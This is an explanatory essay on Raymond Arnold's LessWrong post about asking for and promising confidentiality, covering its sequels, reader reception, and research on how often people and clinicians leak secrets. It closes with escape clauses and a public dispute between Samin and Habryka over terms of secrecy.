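# Raymond Arnold's "Can you keep this confidential? How do you know?" and the norms of keeping confidences

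## The post and the circle it was written for

*Can you keep this confidential? How do you know?* (2020) is a short essay by Raymond Arnold, one of the people who run the internet forum LessWrong. Arnold argues that people ask for confidentiality, and agree to it, far too casually. He says the person asking rarely finds out whether the other is good at keeping secrets, and the two seldom settle what keeping this one would involve. He wants people to discuss both before sharing private information. The essay is based on Arnold's own experience, including his own failures, and his general claims about people are impressions of those around him. He did not run a survey or experiment.

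### The setting

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and large risks to humanity, including AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about those risks, founded it. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, activity had dwindled by 2015, and a full-time team relaunched it on new software in late 2017. Arnold, who posts as Raemon, belongs to that team and was still a moderator in August 2026. According to LessWrong's staff page, he has organised for the community since 2011, starting with the Secular Solstice, a non-religious winter gathering, and worked for a time at Spotify.

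Arnold's circle of friends and colleagues overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and in particular with its grantmakers. He says that the personal and the professional blur there. In a talk on the subject, he said that a passing comment about a friend can directly affect whether somebody else funds that friend. Some people hold back in conversation because they fear for their careers. When asked how often any of this came up, he guessed from memory that he had dealt with about ten people for whom a shared understanding of secrecy had mattered.

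Some conversations in this circle also touch on infohazards. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had a draft of *Information Hazards* out by 2009. The published paper (Bostrom, 2011) defines information hazards as risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm or enables someone to do it. On LessWrong the word has come to mean information that can harm the person who learns it, or others if it spreads, rather than the risk. Arnold says he sometimes talks to people who are exploring ideas of this kind, but he gives no example in the post.

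### What Arnold argues

Arnold begins by admitting that he leaks by default. A leak here is any disclosure, accidental or deliberate, that breaks the terms on which someone received the information. When a topic comes up, he says what he thinks about it and only then remembers that part of it was private. Over a few years he picked up habits that made him better at keeping confidences. Nobody had taught him these habits at school or suggested that he needed them. People seemed to assume that anyone can keep a secret with little effort.

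Arnold gives four examples. Some people say that something is confidential and immediately tell it, which gives the listener a duty they never agreed to. Employers hand new employees a non-disclosure agreement without checking whether they have the skills to honour it, and Arnold suspects, though he says this is unclear, that anyone who refused to sign would lose the job. At a "Circle", a guided group conversation about what the participants are feeling, the organiser at best asks for a show of hands and at worst just declares the room a safe space. At least once, Arnold saw someone he trusted betray that trust. Finally, organisations invite people to report problems in confidence to a human resources department or a designated person. Arnold knew that no one had ever tested whether candidates for those posts could keep quiet.

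These cases involve two different problems: lack of consent and untested ability. A listener who hears the secret before agreeing to anything has had no chance to consent. A human resources officer has consented but may still be bad at keeping secrets. A new employee given a contract faces both problems, since the pressure to sign is strong and nobody has asked whether they can keep a confidence. Arnold treats both as one complaint, but people can agree to keep a secret without anyone checking whether they are able to, which is why his title includes a second question.

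One commenter questioned his picture of workplaces, having spent more than twenty years at companies that all used formal non-disclosure agreements and trained their staff in confidentiality. Arnold replied that he had formed his view mostly at small, new organisations, and asked what the training involved. It consisted of an annual video, some wiki pages and posters, and proper classes for employees who were going to speak in public for the company. Arnold had probably understated how much larger employers do, but a video that teaches the rules doesn't show whether a given employee follows them, which was the check he had found missing.

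People also mean different things by "secret". Some mean a serious oath to take the information to the grave. Others mean only that the listener should keep quiet until the current controversy dies down. In the laxest version, which Arnold describes with a measure from epidemiology, some people merely try to keep the secret's R0, the average number of further people each hearer tells, below one. If ten people know something and each tells two more, twenty new people hear it in the next round and forty in the round after. If only half of the ten pass it on, to one person each, five new people hear it, and the spread tends to die out. Someone who aims at this has made a real effort but may still have told somebody, which the secret's owner might regard as a betrayal.

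A member of the audience at Arnold's talk asked whether keeping confidences matters much outside company contracts and state secrets. Arnold concedes that most secrets are not a big deal. But because most are minor, people get out of the habit of checking which ones are serious. In the discussion after the talk, he described how this goes wrong. Someone asks for secrecy as a formality, and the other person makes only a casual effort to keep it. The information then leaks and does more damage than anyone expected, and the person who asked judges the leak as though it had broken a solemn promise.

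Arnold gives two reasons for caring about confidentiality more than most people do. The first is that his setting involves grants and infohazards. The second is that he wants to be a reliable agent with whom others can coordinate in complicated matters. He thinks that being able to exchange information, or dependably withhold it, makes otherwise unavailable strategies possible. For instance, two grantmakers can compare frank notes on an applicant only if each trusts the other not to repeat them. The second reason would also apply to someone with no connection to effective altruism, though its importance depends on how often such situations arise.

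The post ends with a warning to organisations. Arnold says that an organisation that promises its clients privacy, but never checks that its employees can keep a confidence, is creating "integrity debt" that it will have to deal with sooner or later. He does not define the term, but it resembles "technical debt", the programmer's name for shortcuts in code that save time now and create more work later. The comparison fits well enough, because the promise brings in trust at once while the work that would justify the trust remains undone. Arnold cites no organisation that had to deal with such a debt, so his prediction rests only on its plausibility.

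### The practice, step by step

Arnold says he has no clear next action to recommend to everybody, but he describes his own routine. It starts with a trigger-action plan (TAP), a habit of the form "when I notice X, I do Y". When he notices that a conversation or relationship is heading towards a point where one party might want to tell the other something private, he says that he would like a short discussion about privacy first.

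Arnold has to notice early that a conversation is drifting toward a secret. Suppose a colleague says, "There's something odd about how that grant got approved." If Arnold waits for an explicit request for secrecy, it may come with the secret or after it, when it is too late to decline. Drift is a vaguer cue than a request, but it comes in time. He told his audience that noticing the moment is much of the difficulty. Ideally, he discusses confidentiality even earlier, once he can tell that he and another person will know each other for a long time and that secrets are likely to come up.

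Before anyone shares the information, the two people discuss how the hearer will treat it, which Arnold calls "meta-discussion" or "meta-conversation". This discussion can itself give things away. A flicker of recognition at a name, for example, may reveal that there is a secret about that person before the two have agreed on anything. So if the possibility of sharing something has only just come up, Arnold avoids looking at the other person's face. Someone else suggested to him that they also leave longer pauses, so that the speed of a reply reveals nothing. Tone of voice can still reveal as much as a face, and Arnold reports no test of either precaution.

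Arnold then asks whether the other person can keep a secret, how they know they can, and what they take "secret" to mean. Most people ask only the first question, and the answer is nearly always yes. The second is about the grounds for that answer, which Arnold says he has almost never heard anyone volunteer. As an example of a good answer, he imagines someone who has received ten pieces of private information over the past few years and accidentally leaked two. The third question reveals whether the other person means an oath or a casual effort, while there is still time to address any difference.

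He also reports that he has leaked at least one important piece of private information in the past few years, and he has not counted the ones he kept. He has been working on the relevant skills and is fairly confident that he can keep something private if he has to, but it takes moderate effort and he has to choose to do it. He therefore asks people not to assume that he is keeping anything private unless he has told them so. His answer is incomplete by his own standard, since no leak rate can be calculated without knowing how many secrets he was told. The request may be the most useful part of the answer, because a listener who says nothing usually seems to have agreed to secrecy, and Arnold makes clear that his silence does not mean this.

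### An earlier version of the habit

Ben Pace, Arnold's colleague on the LessWrong team, had already described opening conversations in a similar way in his 10 December 2019 review of Scott Garrabrant's *On the Chatham House Rule* (2018). The rule lets people at a meeting use what they hear there but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else took part. Garrabrant found that many people at such events did not know about the ban on naming participants, and that he kept breaking it himself. He once forwarded his wife an email about an event with every attendee's address visible. After another event, he mentioned that "someone" had given a talk on a certain subject, and his listener, who had seen the talk, knew at once who he meant. He proposed that organisers keep attendance secret only for those who ask, and that everyone spend three minutes at the start thinking about what they are agreeing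 to.

The replies supported his point that people were confused about the rule more than they supported his reading of it. One commenter on *On the Chatham House Rule* thought he was applying the rule more strictly than anyone intended, and another quoted the institute's own advice to consider its spirit. A third had kept an attendance list secret and found that people thought this unreasonable. The rule was in use at AI safety meetings, including the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AI workshop and the annual workshops of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so people who had attended the same kinds of meetings had different ideas of what they owed each other.

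Pace at first took Garrabrant's post for an irritating technicality. By the time of his review he saw it as one case of a wider pattern, in which simple-looking secrecy norms demand far more than anyone expected. He wrote that discretion had given him no trouble for most of his life, but that in the previous two years it had changed how he behaved. He now began many interactions by spending 5 to 25 minutes on what each side could disclose, and he regularly turned down information that came with strict conditions. He was not certain what had changed, but part of it was that he disliked talking to people whose opinions rested on secrets they did not mention, and disliked even more being such a person himself. He pointed out that holding back a fact is different from working out what you would have said had you never heard it. He also recalled watching a researcher and a friend discuss secrecy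 for ten minutes, until the researcher realised that secrecy prevented them from giving their reasons.

Pace described nearly the same habit seven months before Arnold and, unlike Arnold, put a figure on its price. But Pace is troubled by the terms of secrecy and whether to accept them. He writes as someone who can keep a secret and resents what doing so does to his conversation. Arnold also doubts whether someone who promises secrecy can keep the promise. Because Pace and Arnold worked together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

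### Publication and reception

The post began as a talk. LessWrong was holding online sessions where its authors each spoke for three to five minutes and then took questions. The announcement for one session, *Sunday July 19, 1pm (PDT)* (2020), lists Arnold's topic as "Intentional Privacy Practices". He had picked it at the last minute, after deciding that he did not understand his original topic well enough to speak on it. He posted the written version a little over a day after the talk, on 21 July by the site's clock.

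The post's first title was "Can you keep a secret?" Arnold considered several wordings and chose this one because the phrase is common and he thought more people would click on it. A commenter argued that someone who asks this question is, to some extent, announcing a piece of gossip, and that "secret" mostly means "don't tell anyone it came from me". Arnold replied that the comment made him rather regret the choice. The post is about people using one word for different things, and "secret" in its own title led readers to focus on gossip, which he had meant to include but not to make central.

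A moderator marked the post as "curated", a label for posts that the team wants more people to read, and explained that LessWrong had covered the subject too little and that differing privacy norms had drawn many people into conflict. It had two sequels. *Parameters of Privacy* (29 July 2020) goes through the terms two people might agree on, and *Privacy and Manipulation* (5 December 2021) is about people who use confidentiality as cover for harm. Both were less popular than the original, which has 163 points from readers' votes on LessWrong's *Privacy / Confidentiality / Secrecy* page, compared with 31 for the first sequel and 80 for the second.

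Each year, LessWrong users vote on which older posts have lasted. They nominated 400 posts from 2020, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), and 121 of these received at least one written review and went on to a final vote by 211 people. Arnold's post got two short reviews. One reviewer had learned from conversations with him that keeping secrets is a skill, separate from any principle about when to agree to keep them, and had found this very helpful in deciding about confidentiality agreements. The other, who gave the post a modest "+1", thought it clearly stated a realisation many people in the community had come to, and valued it as a record that the community had once been blasé about secrecy. Both reviews are evidence that the post described something its readers recognised, though neither reviewer reported leaking fewer secrets.

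Arnold's own team later reprinted the post in *The Carving of Reality*, a set of books containing 43 essays. *Book Launch* (2023), which announced the set, lists the post in the contents of the volume "Coordination & Constraint".

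## Can people know how well they keep confidences?

People who ask for secrecy nearly always get a yes, but Arnold thinks they learn very little from it. He argues, with some help from his audience, that keeping a confidence takes skills few people learn and effort that grows with the number of secrets a person holds, and that almost nobody keeps count of their own leaks. So someone can sincerely say they can keep a secret without knowing whether that is true.

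Another, simpler reason to discount the answer is that bad secret-keepers also say yes. Suppose 98 of every 100 reliable people would say yes, and so would 95 of every 100 unreliable people. Hearing a yes should then raise the odds that someone is reliable by only about 3%.

### A skill that few people learn

After the talk, someone asked Arnold how to train people to keep secrets more deliberately. His short answer was lots of thinking and practice. When people notice that a conversation is nearing something private, including secrets they already hold, he would have them slow down and think before each remark, or steer the conversation elsewhere.

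Someone else told Arnold about another method, meant for private facts about an organisation. The user keeps separate mental models of the public and private facts, and uses only one of them while talking. For example, a person who knows that a charity is about to lose its funding would discuss its hiring plans using only what an outsider knows. Arnold says this doesn't work for him yet and that he hasn't really tried it, though it seems to work for at least two people he knows. The evidence that anyone can learn these skills is therefore his own report of improving and what he has heard from a few others.

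Some experimental evidence suggests that good intentions aren't enough. Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, found that speakers were most likely to reveal confidential information when the researchers had told them not to and offered them money for succeeding. Trying harder seems to have made them worse at keeping the information confidential. But Arnold's argument also requires that practice makes people better at it, which is a separate claim.

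One commenter on Arnold's post doubted that there was much of a problem, arguing that a default rule covers 80% of cases and that people either spell out the exceptions, as Boeing does in annual training, or know them from their group, as gossiping teenagers do. Arnold replied that people who have no trouble with this are probably not his audience, but that a large part of his social circle is. This narrows his claim considerably. However, the 80% is a guess, and sharing a rule about confidences doesn't show that a listener can follow it. The default can also fail. Another commenter described a "hot seat" group session where nobody mentioned privacy, and one participant later repeated in front of outsiders what another had said there.

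A stronger objection is that large companies do train their staff. One commenter's employer gives its public speakers classes with tests and mock presentations, which come close to the check that Arnold found missing, although they cover few employees. The same commenter finds business secrets fairly easy to keep because the harm from telling is usually obvious. People may disagree about whether telling a private secret does any harm. So the premise that few people learn to keep confidences is more plausible for friendships and small organisations than for big firms.

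### What holding secrets costs

A participant in the discussion after the talk, who posts as jacobjacob, said that one small secret is easy to keep, but that someone with 10 or 100, spread over many people, has to check every sentence they say against all of them. Eventually this interferes with conversation and clear thinking, even if no single secret matters much. A commenter who didn't find secrets much of a burden similarly suggested that Arnold did because he probably hears more of them. On this view, the burden depends on how many people someone talks to, how freely those people confide, and how often they talk. This would explain why sincere people disagree about whether secrecy is hard. It also means that someone who has kept three secrets well may not be able to keep thirty.

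Psychologists have measured part of this burden. In *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets*, Slepian and Greenaway (2018) ran one correlational study and two experiments with more than 600 people. Pursuit (2019), a University of Melbourne publication, reports that the participants held 10,055 secrets for others, an average of 16.8 each. The closer people were to the person who had confided in them, the more their minds wandered to the secret, which predicted both more intimacy and more burden. People also did more concealing when a secret overlapped with their own social network, which also predicted more burden. This fits jacobjacob's account, because a secret about mutual friends is one a speaker has to keep checking for. These results concern what makes a particular secret burdensome, and they don't show how the burden grows with the number of secrets held.

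Thinking about a confidence may be more of a burden than checking one's sentences to protect it. In a review of the field, Slepian (2024) writes that secrets can take up mental space before and after the occasions when people hide them. On *Secrecy*, a page on his research website, he reports that lower well-being is associated with how often people's minds wander to their own secrets, not with how often they conceal them. Other people's secrets may work differently, but if the same holds for them, deflecting questions skilfully would remove only part of the burden.

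Diary studies of people's own secrets lend some support to the suggestion that less sociable people have an easier time keeping confidences. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that people were more likely to conceal a secret when they spent more time than usual with those they were keeping it from.

### What a leak count can show

Arnold bases his claim that almost nobody tracks their leaks on how rarely he has heard anyone mention doing so. The commenter who found secrets easy had asked a friend, and neither could remember ever leaking a personal secret explicitly labelled as one, which the commenter took as two data points in favour of trusting most people. But failing to remember a leak is different from having kept count. The commenter had also passed on some unlabelled news that the teller wanted kept quiet, and blamed this on misjudging unstated feelings. The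 proposed remedy was for the teller to say "please don't tell so-and-so". That would make the teller's wishes clear, but a label can backfire. Bergman (2026), in *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don’t tell anyone!*, cites an earlier finding that the words "Don't tell anyone, but …" made people more likely to pass information on.

Even an honest count leaves a lot of uncertainty. Arnold imagines a report of ten confidences and two accidental leaks. The calculation here is an illustration and isn't in his post. If each confidence is a separate trial with the same unknown chance of a leak, and every leak rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), then after two leaks in ten the expected rate is (2 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 25%. The 95% interval for the person's leak rate runs from roughly 6% to 52%.

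At 95% confidence, ten secrets with no known leak rule out only leak rates above about 26%. Someone who leaks 26% of secrets still has about a one in twenty chance of getting through ten without a leak, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 secrets in a row without a leak.

These figures also depend on every leak coming to light, but the friend who hears the secret may never mention it again, or the leaker may drop a hint without noticing. If only half of a person's leaks come to light, two known leaks suggest about four in total, and a clean record of ten is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 52%. Missed leaks always make the record look better than it is. The assumption that every secret is equally likely to leak is also doubtful, because people guard some more carefully than others. A count is still more useful than a bare yes, because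 it shows that the person has been paying attention.

### Wentworth's problem

John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, told Arnold that people with a good record of keeping secrets have trouble proving it, because a big part of a secret is the fact that it exists. Listing the secrets as proof would leak them, but without a list you have only the person's word. A total such as "ten, and I leaked two" gives away much less, but the listener can't check it. Some leaks become public and damage a person's reputation, while other people can't see the secrets that person kept.

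People also have a motive to hint at what they know, because holding a secret brings status only if others know that you hold one. Bergman studied a thread on the Swedish forum Flashback in which users had discussed a rumoured secret government bunker for about 16 and a half years. Some users mentioned private messages in their public posts, and Bergman read this as a way of telling everybody else that there was information they would not get. He chose not to examine whether the claims about the bunker were true. Somebody who makes a show of discretion may be keeping a secret or bluffing.

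A commenter on Arnold's post had given up on proving a record of keeping secrets and instead described how a secret might get out. A three-year-old who can read sometimes looks at the commenter's screen and asks about phrases in front of other people. The commenter also laughs at funny messages and refuses to lie, so they can decline to elaborate on a secret but can't promise to hide that there is one. After explaining this, they ask whether the other person still wants to tell them. The description breaks no earlier confidence, and a friend could check parts of it. It doesn't show how often the commenter leaks secrets, and it misses any weakness they don't know about, but it lets the other person judge whether a particular secret would be safe.

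Ben Pace suggested testing people with small secrets. He said that others seldom learn of it when someone keeps only enormous secrets, so small ones are often the only way to check. The test works best for catching careless people. The tester sees only the leaks that get back to them, and a few successes prove little, as the figures for ten secrets show. People may also take less care with a secret they consider trivial. Another participant in the same discussion said he mostly asks for secrecy as a social nicety, so leaking one of his secrets might be weak evidence of how someone would treat a serious one.

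Arnold doubted that people can avoid giving away any evidence that they have secrets. He thought it slightly better to use a Glomar response, a standing reply that neither confirms nor denies, whether or not there is anything to hide. The name comes from a ship about which the CIA gave such an answer in the 1970s. The reply works only if people use it consistently. For example, someone might have secrets about 10 of 100 topics. If they give the reply on those 10 and on 9 of the others, then 10 of the 19 replies, or 53%, conceal a real secret. If they give it on all 100, the listener learns nothing and should still put the chance of a secret at 10%.

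In one commenter's example, a group goes round the table asking whether each person has ever cheated. You haven't, but a friend has told you in confidence that they have. If you truthfully say no and your friend declines to answer, the refusal stands out, so you protect your friend by declining too. This means that people with nothing to hide must also look evasive. Glomar responses don't solve Wentworth's problem, since they make a good record even harder to display. However, a friend who already knows that someone has nothing to hide can notice whether they still give the same reply.

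### How often people pass on what others confide

Researchers can get around Wentworth's problem by asking people anonymously. The psychologists Salerno and Slepian (2022), in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People’s Secrets*, gave 152 people a list of 20 things people commonly keep secret, from theft to planning a surprise. For each, participants reported whether someone they knew had confided such a secret and whether they had revealed it to anyone. They had heard 1,843 secrets and revealed 475, or 26%. The rate ranged from 13% for a non-drug habit or addiction to 32% for having physically hurt someone. In a companion study, 150 people reported having revealed 620 of the 2,064 secrets they had learned by any route, or 30%. Salerno told ASU News (2022), Arizona State University's news service, that she and Slepian had expected a much lower rate for secrets that the owner had confided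 directly.

By this measure, Arnold's imagined person with two leaks in ten is slightly better than average. Without better evidence, someone asking for secrecy can assume that about one confided secret in four gets passed on. The result also suggests that people could count their own leaks by going through confided secrets one kind at a time, since participants did this for about twelve secrets each.

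The study supports Arnold's distrust of casual promises better than it supports his explanation. Salerno and Slepian did not ask whether the listener had promised anything, or separate slips from deliberate telling. They counted someone who sought help for a friend who was self-harming the same as someone who gossiped. Across the paper's nine studies, moral outrage made people more willing to reveal a secret as punishment. Learning to notice sensitive topics and change the subject cannot prevent that kind of leak. The paper leaves the question of how "good" someone is at keeping secrets to future research. It also relies on memory, and people are more likely to remember a decision to tell than a hint they never noticed.

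Cowan's findings in *Secrets and Misperceptions* (2014) are more encouraging. Cowan, a sociologist, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,640 American adults about miscarriages and abortions among people they knew. They had passed on 31% of the miscarriages and 16% of the abortions they heard about. Salerno and Slepian's participants also revealed 16% of confided abortions, but that was only 10 of 63 cases. Each person who heard about a miscarriage told an average of 0.85 others, and each person who heard about an abortion told 0.35. Both figures are below one, the limit that Arnold's laxest secret-keepers aim to stay under. The lower figure for abortion suggests that people guard the more stigmatised secret more closely without discussing terms, which lends some support to the commenter who believed in a shared default. But Cowan did not record whether anyone had asked for or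 promised secrecy, so her figures don't measure how often people break their word.

### Breaches by clinicians

Doctors and nurses have a professional duty of confidentiality, so their lapses can show whether knowing the rule is enough to make people keep confidences. For *Elevator talk* (1995), Ubel, Zell and colleagues sent four observers to ride the lifts in five hospitals and listen to staff. They heard 39 inappropriate comments on 36 of 259 rides (13.9%). Only 18 of the comments breached confidentiality, so at most 7% of rides included a breach. The rest included insulting remarks about patients and complaints about the hospital, though later writers have sometimes treated all 39 as breaches.

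In a much larger study, *Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice* (2016), Beltran-Aroca, Girela-Lopez and colleagues trained medical students to record breaches during their placements at a Spanish university hospital with 1,197 beds. The students recorded 520 breaches in 33,157 hours, which the researchers give as one every 62.5 hours. More than half involved patient information being looked up by, or disclosed to, people who had no part in the patient's care. In others, staff left records open on a counter or unattended in a corridor. The researchers believed that most breaches were unintentional, and attributed them to carelessness and ignorance of the legal and ethical consequences.

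This is good evidence for Arnold's point that agreeing to keep something private doesn't guarantee success, even among professionals. It is weaker evidence about skill. Some breaches happened because the hospital had no private room for talking to families, which personal discretion would not fix. The study also did not count the confidences that staff kept, so there is no leak rate to compare with two in ten, and it did not test whether better training would have helped.

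The number of breaches recorded depends heavily on how observers look for them. Beltran-Aroca and colleagues compare their result with an earlier American study by Mlinek and Pierce, who recorded between 3 and 24 breaches an hour in the patient care areas of one emergency department, roughly 190 to 1,500 times the Spanish rate. Mlinek and Pierce counted a wider range of incidents and placed their observers where breaches were likely, while the Spanish students recorded what they came across on their normal rounds. Most people who try to count their own breaches have less information than those students, because they hear only about the ones that somebody mentions to them.

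## What a promise of confidentiality covers, and when it should yield

Someone who never lets anything slip can still break a confidence if they and the other person had different ideas of what it covered. Arnold's first sequel, *Parameters of Privacy*, goes through what they might settle beforehand. He would start by asking whether the matter is very important. Often the other person only wants him not to blab in public, and the discussion can end there. Arnold wants to ask even when the answer seems obvious, because someone in a power struggle can exploit vagueness about how seriously to take a secret.

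### The terms

If more is at stake, Arnold would establish whether he is making a promise, by which he means a commitment that gives the other person good reason to trust him less if he breaks it. A good-faith effort is a real attempt to keep something private, but without that commitment. He worries about customs that push people into casual promises they can't keep, because most people will then have broken one, and others can choose whom to punish for it.

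The speaker and listener also need to agree on who must not find out, and how strictly the listener must keep the secret. On the strictest terms, the listener gives away nothing that would help anyone guess, even by a facial expression. Arnold thinks this is too hard to expect of people in general. On slightly looser terms, the listener may say that confidentiality prevents them from discussing something, which reveals that there is a secret. On still looser terms, the listener may tell some people, as long as the news travels no more than an agreed number of steps or never reaches a particular person. They might also be allowed to discuss the situation without the identifying details.

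Any of these terms can include an exception for a confidant. Arnold emphasizes this exception because he finds it a burden to have nobody who can help him think through what a secret implies.

Arnold cares how long he must keep a secret because most of his reluctance to accept secrets comes from their piling up. A secret that lapses when a product launches or a controversy dies down stops taking up his attention. Ben Pace said after Arnold's talk that he was much more likely to accept a secret for three months than for four years or forever.

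Finally, a promise can include escape clauses, conditions stated in advance under which the listener may disclose the secret. Some cover ordinary inconvenience, such as when Alice's secret makes it hard to talk openly with Bob about something else and telling Bob would almost certainly hurt nobody. Arnold would rather raise this possibility with Alice before he agrees to anything, because people end up feeling betrayed when listeners decide alone to disclose whenever it suits them. Other clauses cover people who use secrecy to hide harm.

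### What "R0 below one" allows

When people begin to confide in him, Arnold tells them that by default he will try a little to keep the secret's R0 below one, meaning that each person who learns it tells fewer than one other person on average. If they want more than that, they are asking him for a favour.

This default allows more spread than it may seem to. If each hearer tells an average of R0 new people, and R0 is below one, the expected total, including the first hearer, is 1 / (1 − R0). That is two people at an R0 of 0.5 and ten at 0.9. Cowan's survey figures of 0.85 for miscarriages and 0.35 for abortions would give about 6.7 and 1.5 people, if everyone further down the chain passed the news on at the same rate and never told someone who already knew.

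An average also doesn't show who hears the secret. At an R0 of 0.5, the one extra person who hears it might be Charlie, the only person Alice wanted to keep it from. If she is worried about Charlie, she needs a promise that names him.

When Arnold has to share semi-private information, he also tries by default to get the next people to accept stricter terms than he did. Suppose he tells two people, and they and everyone after them tell 0.25 others on average. The expected number of people who hear it, directly or indirectly, from him is then 2 / (1 − 0.25), or about 2.7. If each of them instead told two people, as he had, the number of new hearers would double every round.

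### How an honest answer sounds

Arnold doesn't expect people to negotiate all of this every time. He usually interrupts for a brief talk and otherwise relies on defaults. He doesn't normally make promises, but he offers a low-effort "pseudoprivacy", clearly labelled as unreliable, and is fairly quick to offer a good-faith effort at confidentiality to people who need it. For anything stricter, he almost always wants a confidant who can give him an outside view.

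A commenter on *Parameters of Privacy* saw a problem with offering only a good-faith effort to keep a secret. Suppose somebody lets a secret out by accident, feels exposed, and asks you to keep it. They want to hear that it's safe with you. If you say you'll try but can't promise, they may think you don't care. The commenter thinks people already expect each other to be somewhat fallible, so mentioning it can suggest more doubt than you mean.

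This is a good objection to Arnold's wording, especially when the secret has already been shared. His method helps least then, because there is nothing left to negotiate. But people later hold the comforting answer against the listener, as Arnold complained in his talk. A narrower promise might work better than either answer. "I won't mention this to anyone at work" is reassuring and specific, and most people could keep it.

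### Dave

In the second sequel, from December 2021, Arnold describes someone he calls Dave, who repeatedly asked him for promises of confidentiality, sometimes after he had already told Arnold something. At the end of one long conversation about Dave's worldview and worries, Arnold asked whether it was meant to be confidential. Dave sounded alarmed and said he would never have told him all this if he had thought Arnold might share it. Arnold was annoyed but agreed to keep it confidential.

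On another occasion, Dave asked Arnold for a specific promise before saying anything, and Arnold gave it. Arnold calls these ideal conditions for privacy. Dave then told him stories in which somebody had harmed themselves as a result of dealing with Dave, and Arnold found this promise the most frustrating. Discussing terms in advance had not protected him, because he agreed to terms that gave him no way out.

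Later it emerged that a number of people were having bad experiences with Dave. Many had had similar conversations with him, some under a promise of confidentiality and some not, and they needed to compare notes to work out whether he was dangerous. Dave had told people most of it without conditions, but it was still hard to discuss openly without betraying the promises. One reason, according to a commenter, is that someone who knows a secret may decide that they would have found out anyway and are free to speak, but the person who told them will probably disagree.

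Arnold revealed some of what he knew when it seemed really important. He accepted that this made him less trustworthy in one way, but thought that if he stayed silent, manipulators could use him, which would also make him untrustworthy. He wrote about it partly so that it would count against him and others would have an accurate picture of him. He gives few details because giving more would break further commitments, so readers have only his word that Dave was harmful and that the disclosures were justified.

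A second person, Carla, never asked Arnold for a promise. She relied on the custom that you don't repeat what a troubled friend tells you. Once, when the conversation came near something that might have been damning, he asked a question, got an evasive answer and let it go. He took another few years to conclude that she was untrustworthy. He had failed to pay attention, and an escape clause would not have helped because he had promised nothing.

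### Testing the escape clause

By July 2020 Arnold was attaching a clause to all his promises of privacy. He may carefully share some of a confidence if he comes to believe that it is part of a manipulative pattern that is harming people. When he suspects this, he first shares as little as possible with a confidant who promises a high degree of secrecy. He might start treating the person as an adversary only if several confidants agree that the person is acting in bad faith.

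A commenter on the second sequel objected that some people will talk only under a strong guarantee. Some are working through wrongs they have done, and talking helps them stop. Others have done nothing wrong but are terrified that they have, and these often include abuse victims who were taught that the abuse was their fault. Arnold's clause seems likely to frighten these people off, because someone who already suspects that they are the abuser has good reason to fear that Arnold will think so too.

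Arnold would probably never offer completely reliable secrecy. If the conversation seemed important, he might agree with the other person on about two confidants they both trust, from different parts of their social circle, and consult only them. He says he doesn't know what to do when somebody has something worth hearing but doesn't trust his judgement enough to tell him.

Secrecy can hurt abuse victims too. Another commenter knew of someone who had left an abusive relationship and later resumed contact with the abuser. The abuser asked for the contact to stay secret, so the victim's friends couldn't step in. Whether concern for victims supports an absolute guarantee therefore depends a good deal on whether the victim or the abuser is asking for silence.

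The first commenter had compared such guarantees to those of priests and therapists. Arnold replied that he hopes priests and therapists are trained to deal with manipulative people, and that they are somewhat removed from the social lives of those who confide in them. In a few relationships, he had felt like a priest or therapist to someone who confessed to manipulating others, and had gradually realised that they were manipulating him too.

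Not all professions guarantee absolute confidentiality. A commenter who practises Zen explained that Catholic priests must keep what they hear in confession secret even if the law orders them to report it, whereas a Zen teacher may ask other teachers for advice or report a danger to the authorities. Another commenter quoted the American Bar Association's model rule, which allows lawyers to disclose what is needed to prevent a client from using their services to commit certain serious financial crimes or frauds.

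These examples support having an escape clause, but they also show that Arnold's is too vague. A client can read the lawyers' rule and tell fairly well whether it would apply. Arnold's depends on whether he comes to see a pattern as manipulative, a word he finds hard to define, and one commenter said they wouldn't know what he meant by it. In case he discovers another gap, he is also considering a more general clause, under which he would try to bear as much of the harm as he can if he ever has to go back on a promise. That clause is so wide that a promise with it attached would be hard to tell apart from a good-faith effort.

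### Samin and Habryka

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka and Mikhail Samin argued in public over terms that one of them had refused to accept. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, where Arnold works. Samin had been helping with a project that also involved Habryka and a third party, whom neither man has named. In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin (2025) writes that he told Habryka about some of the third party's plans so that he and Habryka could coordinate. Both men wanted to stop AI from killing everyone, but Habryka disliked the third party and didn't want it to gain power.

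Right after the conversation, Samin messaged Habryka to ask him not to act on the information except to talk to or coordinate with the third party. Habryka's reply, which Samin gives in a revised version of his post *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, came a week later and began, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". Habryka wrote that he wouldn't go public but would of course consider the information in his plans. He added that Samin could ask for confidentiality in advance and that he would usually say no.

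Samin's request was retroactive, meaning he made it after sharing the information. It was also a non-use request, because he asked Habryka not to act on the information in certain ways, which is different from asking him not to repeat it. People can make either kind of request without the other, and Habryka treats them differently.

When someone asks Habryka to keep something confidential after telling him, he agrees if he would have accepted the terms beforehand. Otherwise, the other person can offer him something to make up for the burden, or he may make a weaker promise, such as to tell only his team or his partner. He says he almost always honours a request to treat something as sensitive, and his colleague Pace confirmed that Habryka keeps many secrets. This is hard to reconcile with his telling Samin that he usually refuses, and Samin might reasonably have taken that message for the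 whole policy.

Habryka objected mainly to the limit on use, which he considered much more demanding than secrecy. He would have refused it in advance too, and Samin would then not have told him. He doesn't know how to stop information from influencing his plans, or whether the limit would let him put it in his private notes or his team's weekly memo. If he later competed with the third party, he couldn't make decisions as though he had never heard of its plans.

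Samin says he never asked for that. He wanted Habryka not to deliberately use the information against the third party, and would have accepted a reply that it was bound to affect Habryka's thinking but that he wouldn't actively use it for anything except coordination. Samin also says he would have offered something reasonable in return if he had known that was an option. Habryka wrote in the thread that the closest they might have come to a deal was for Samin to acknowledge the burden and owe him "a really small favor", though he doubted this would have worked.

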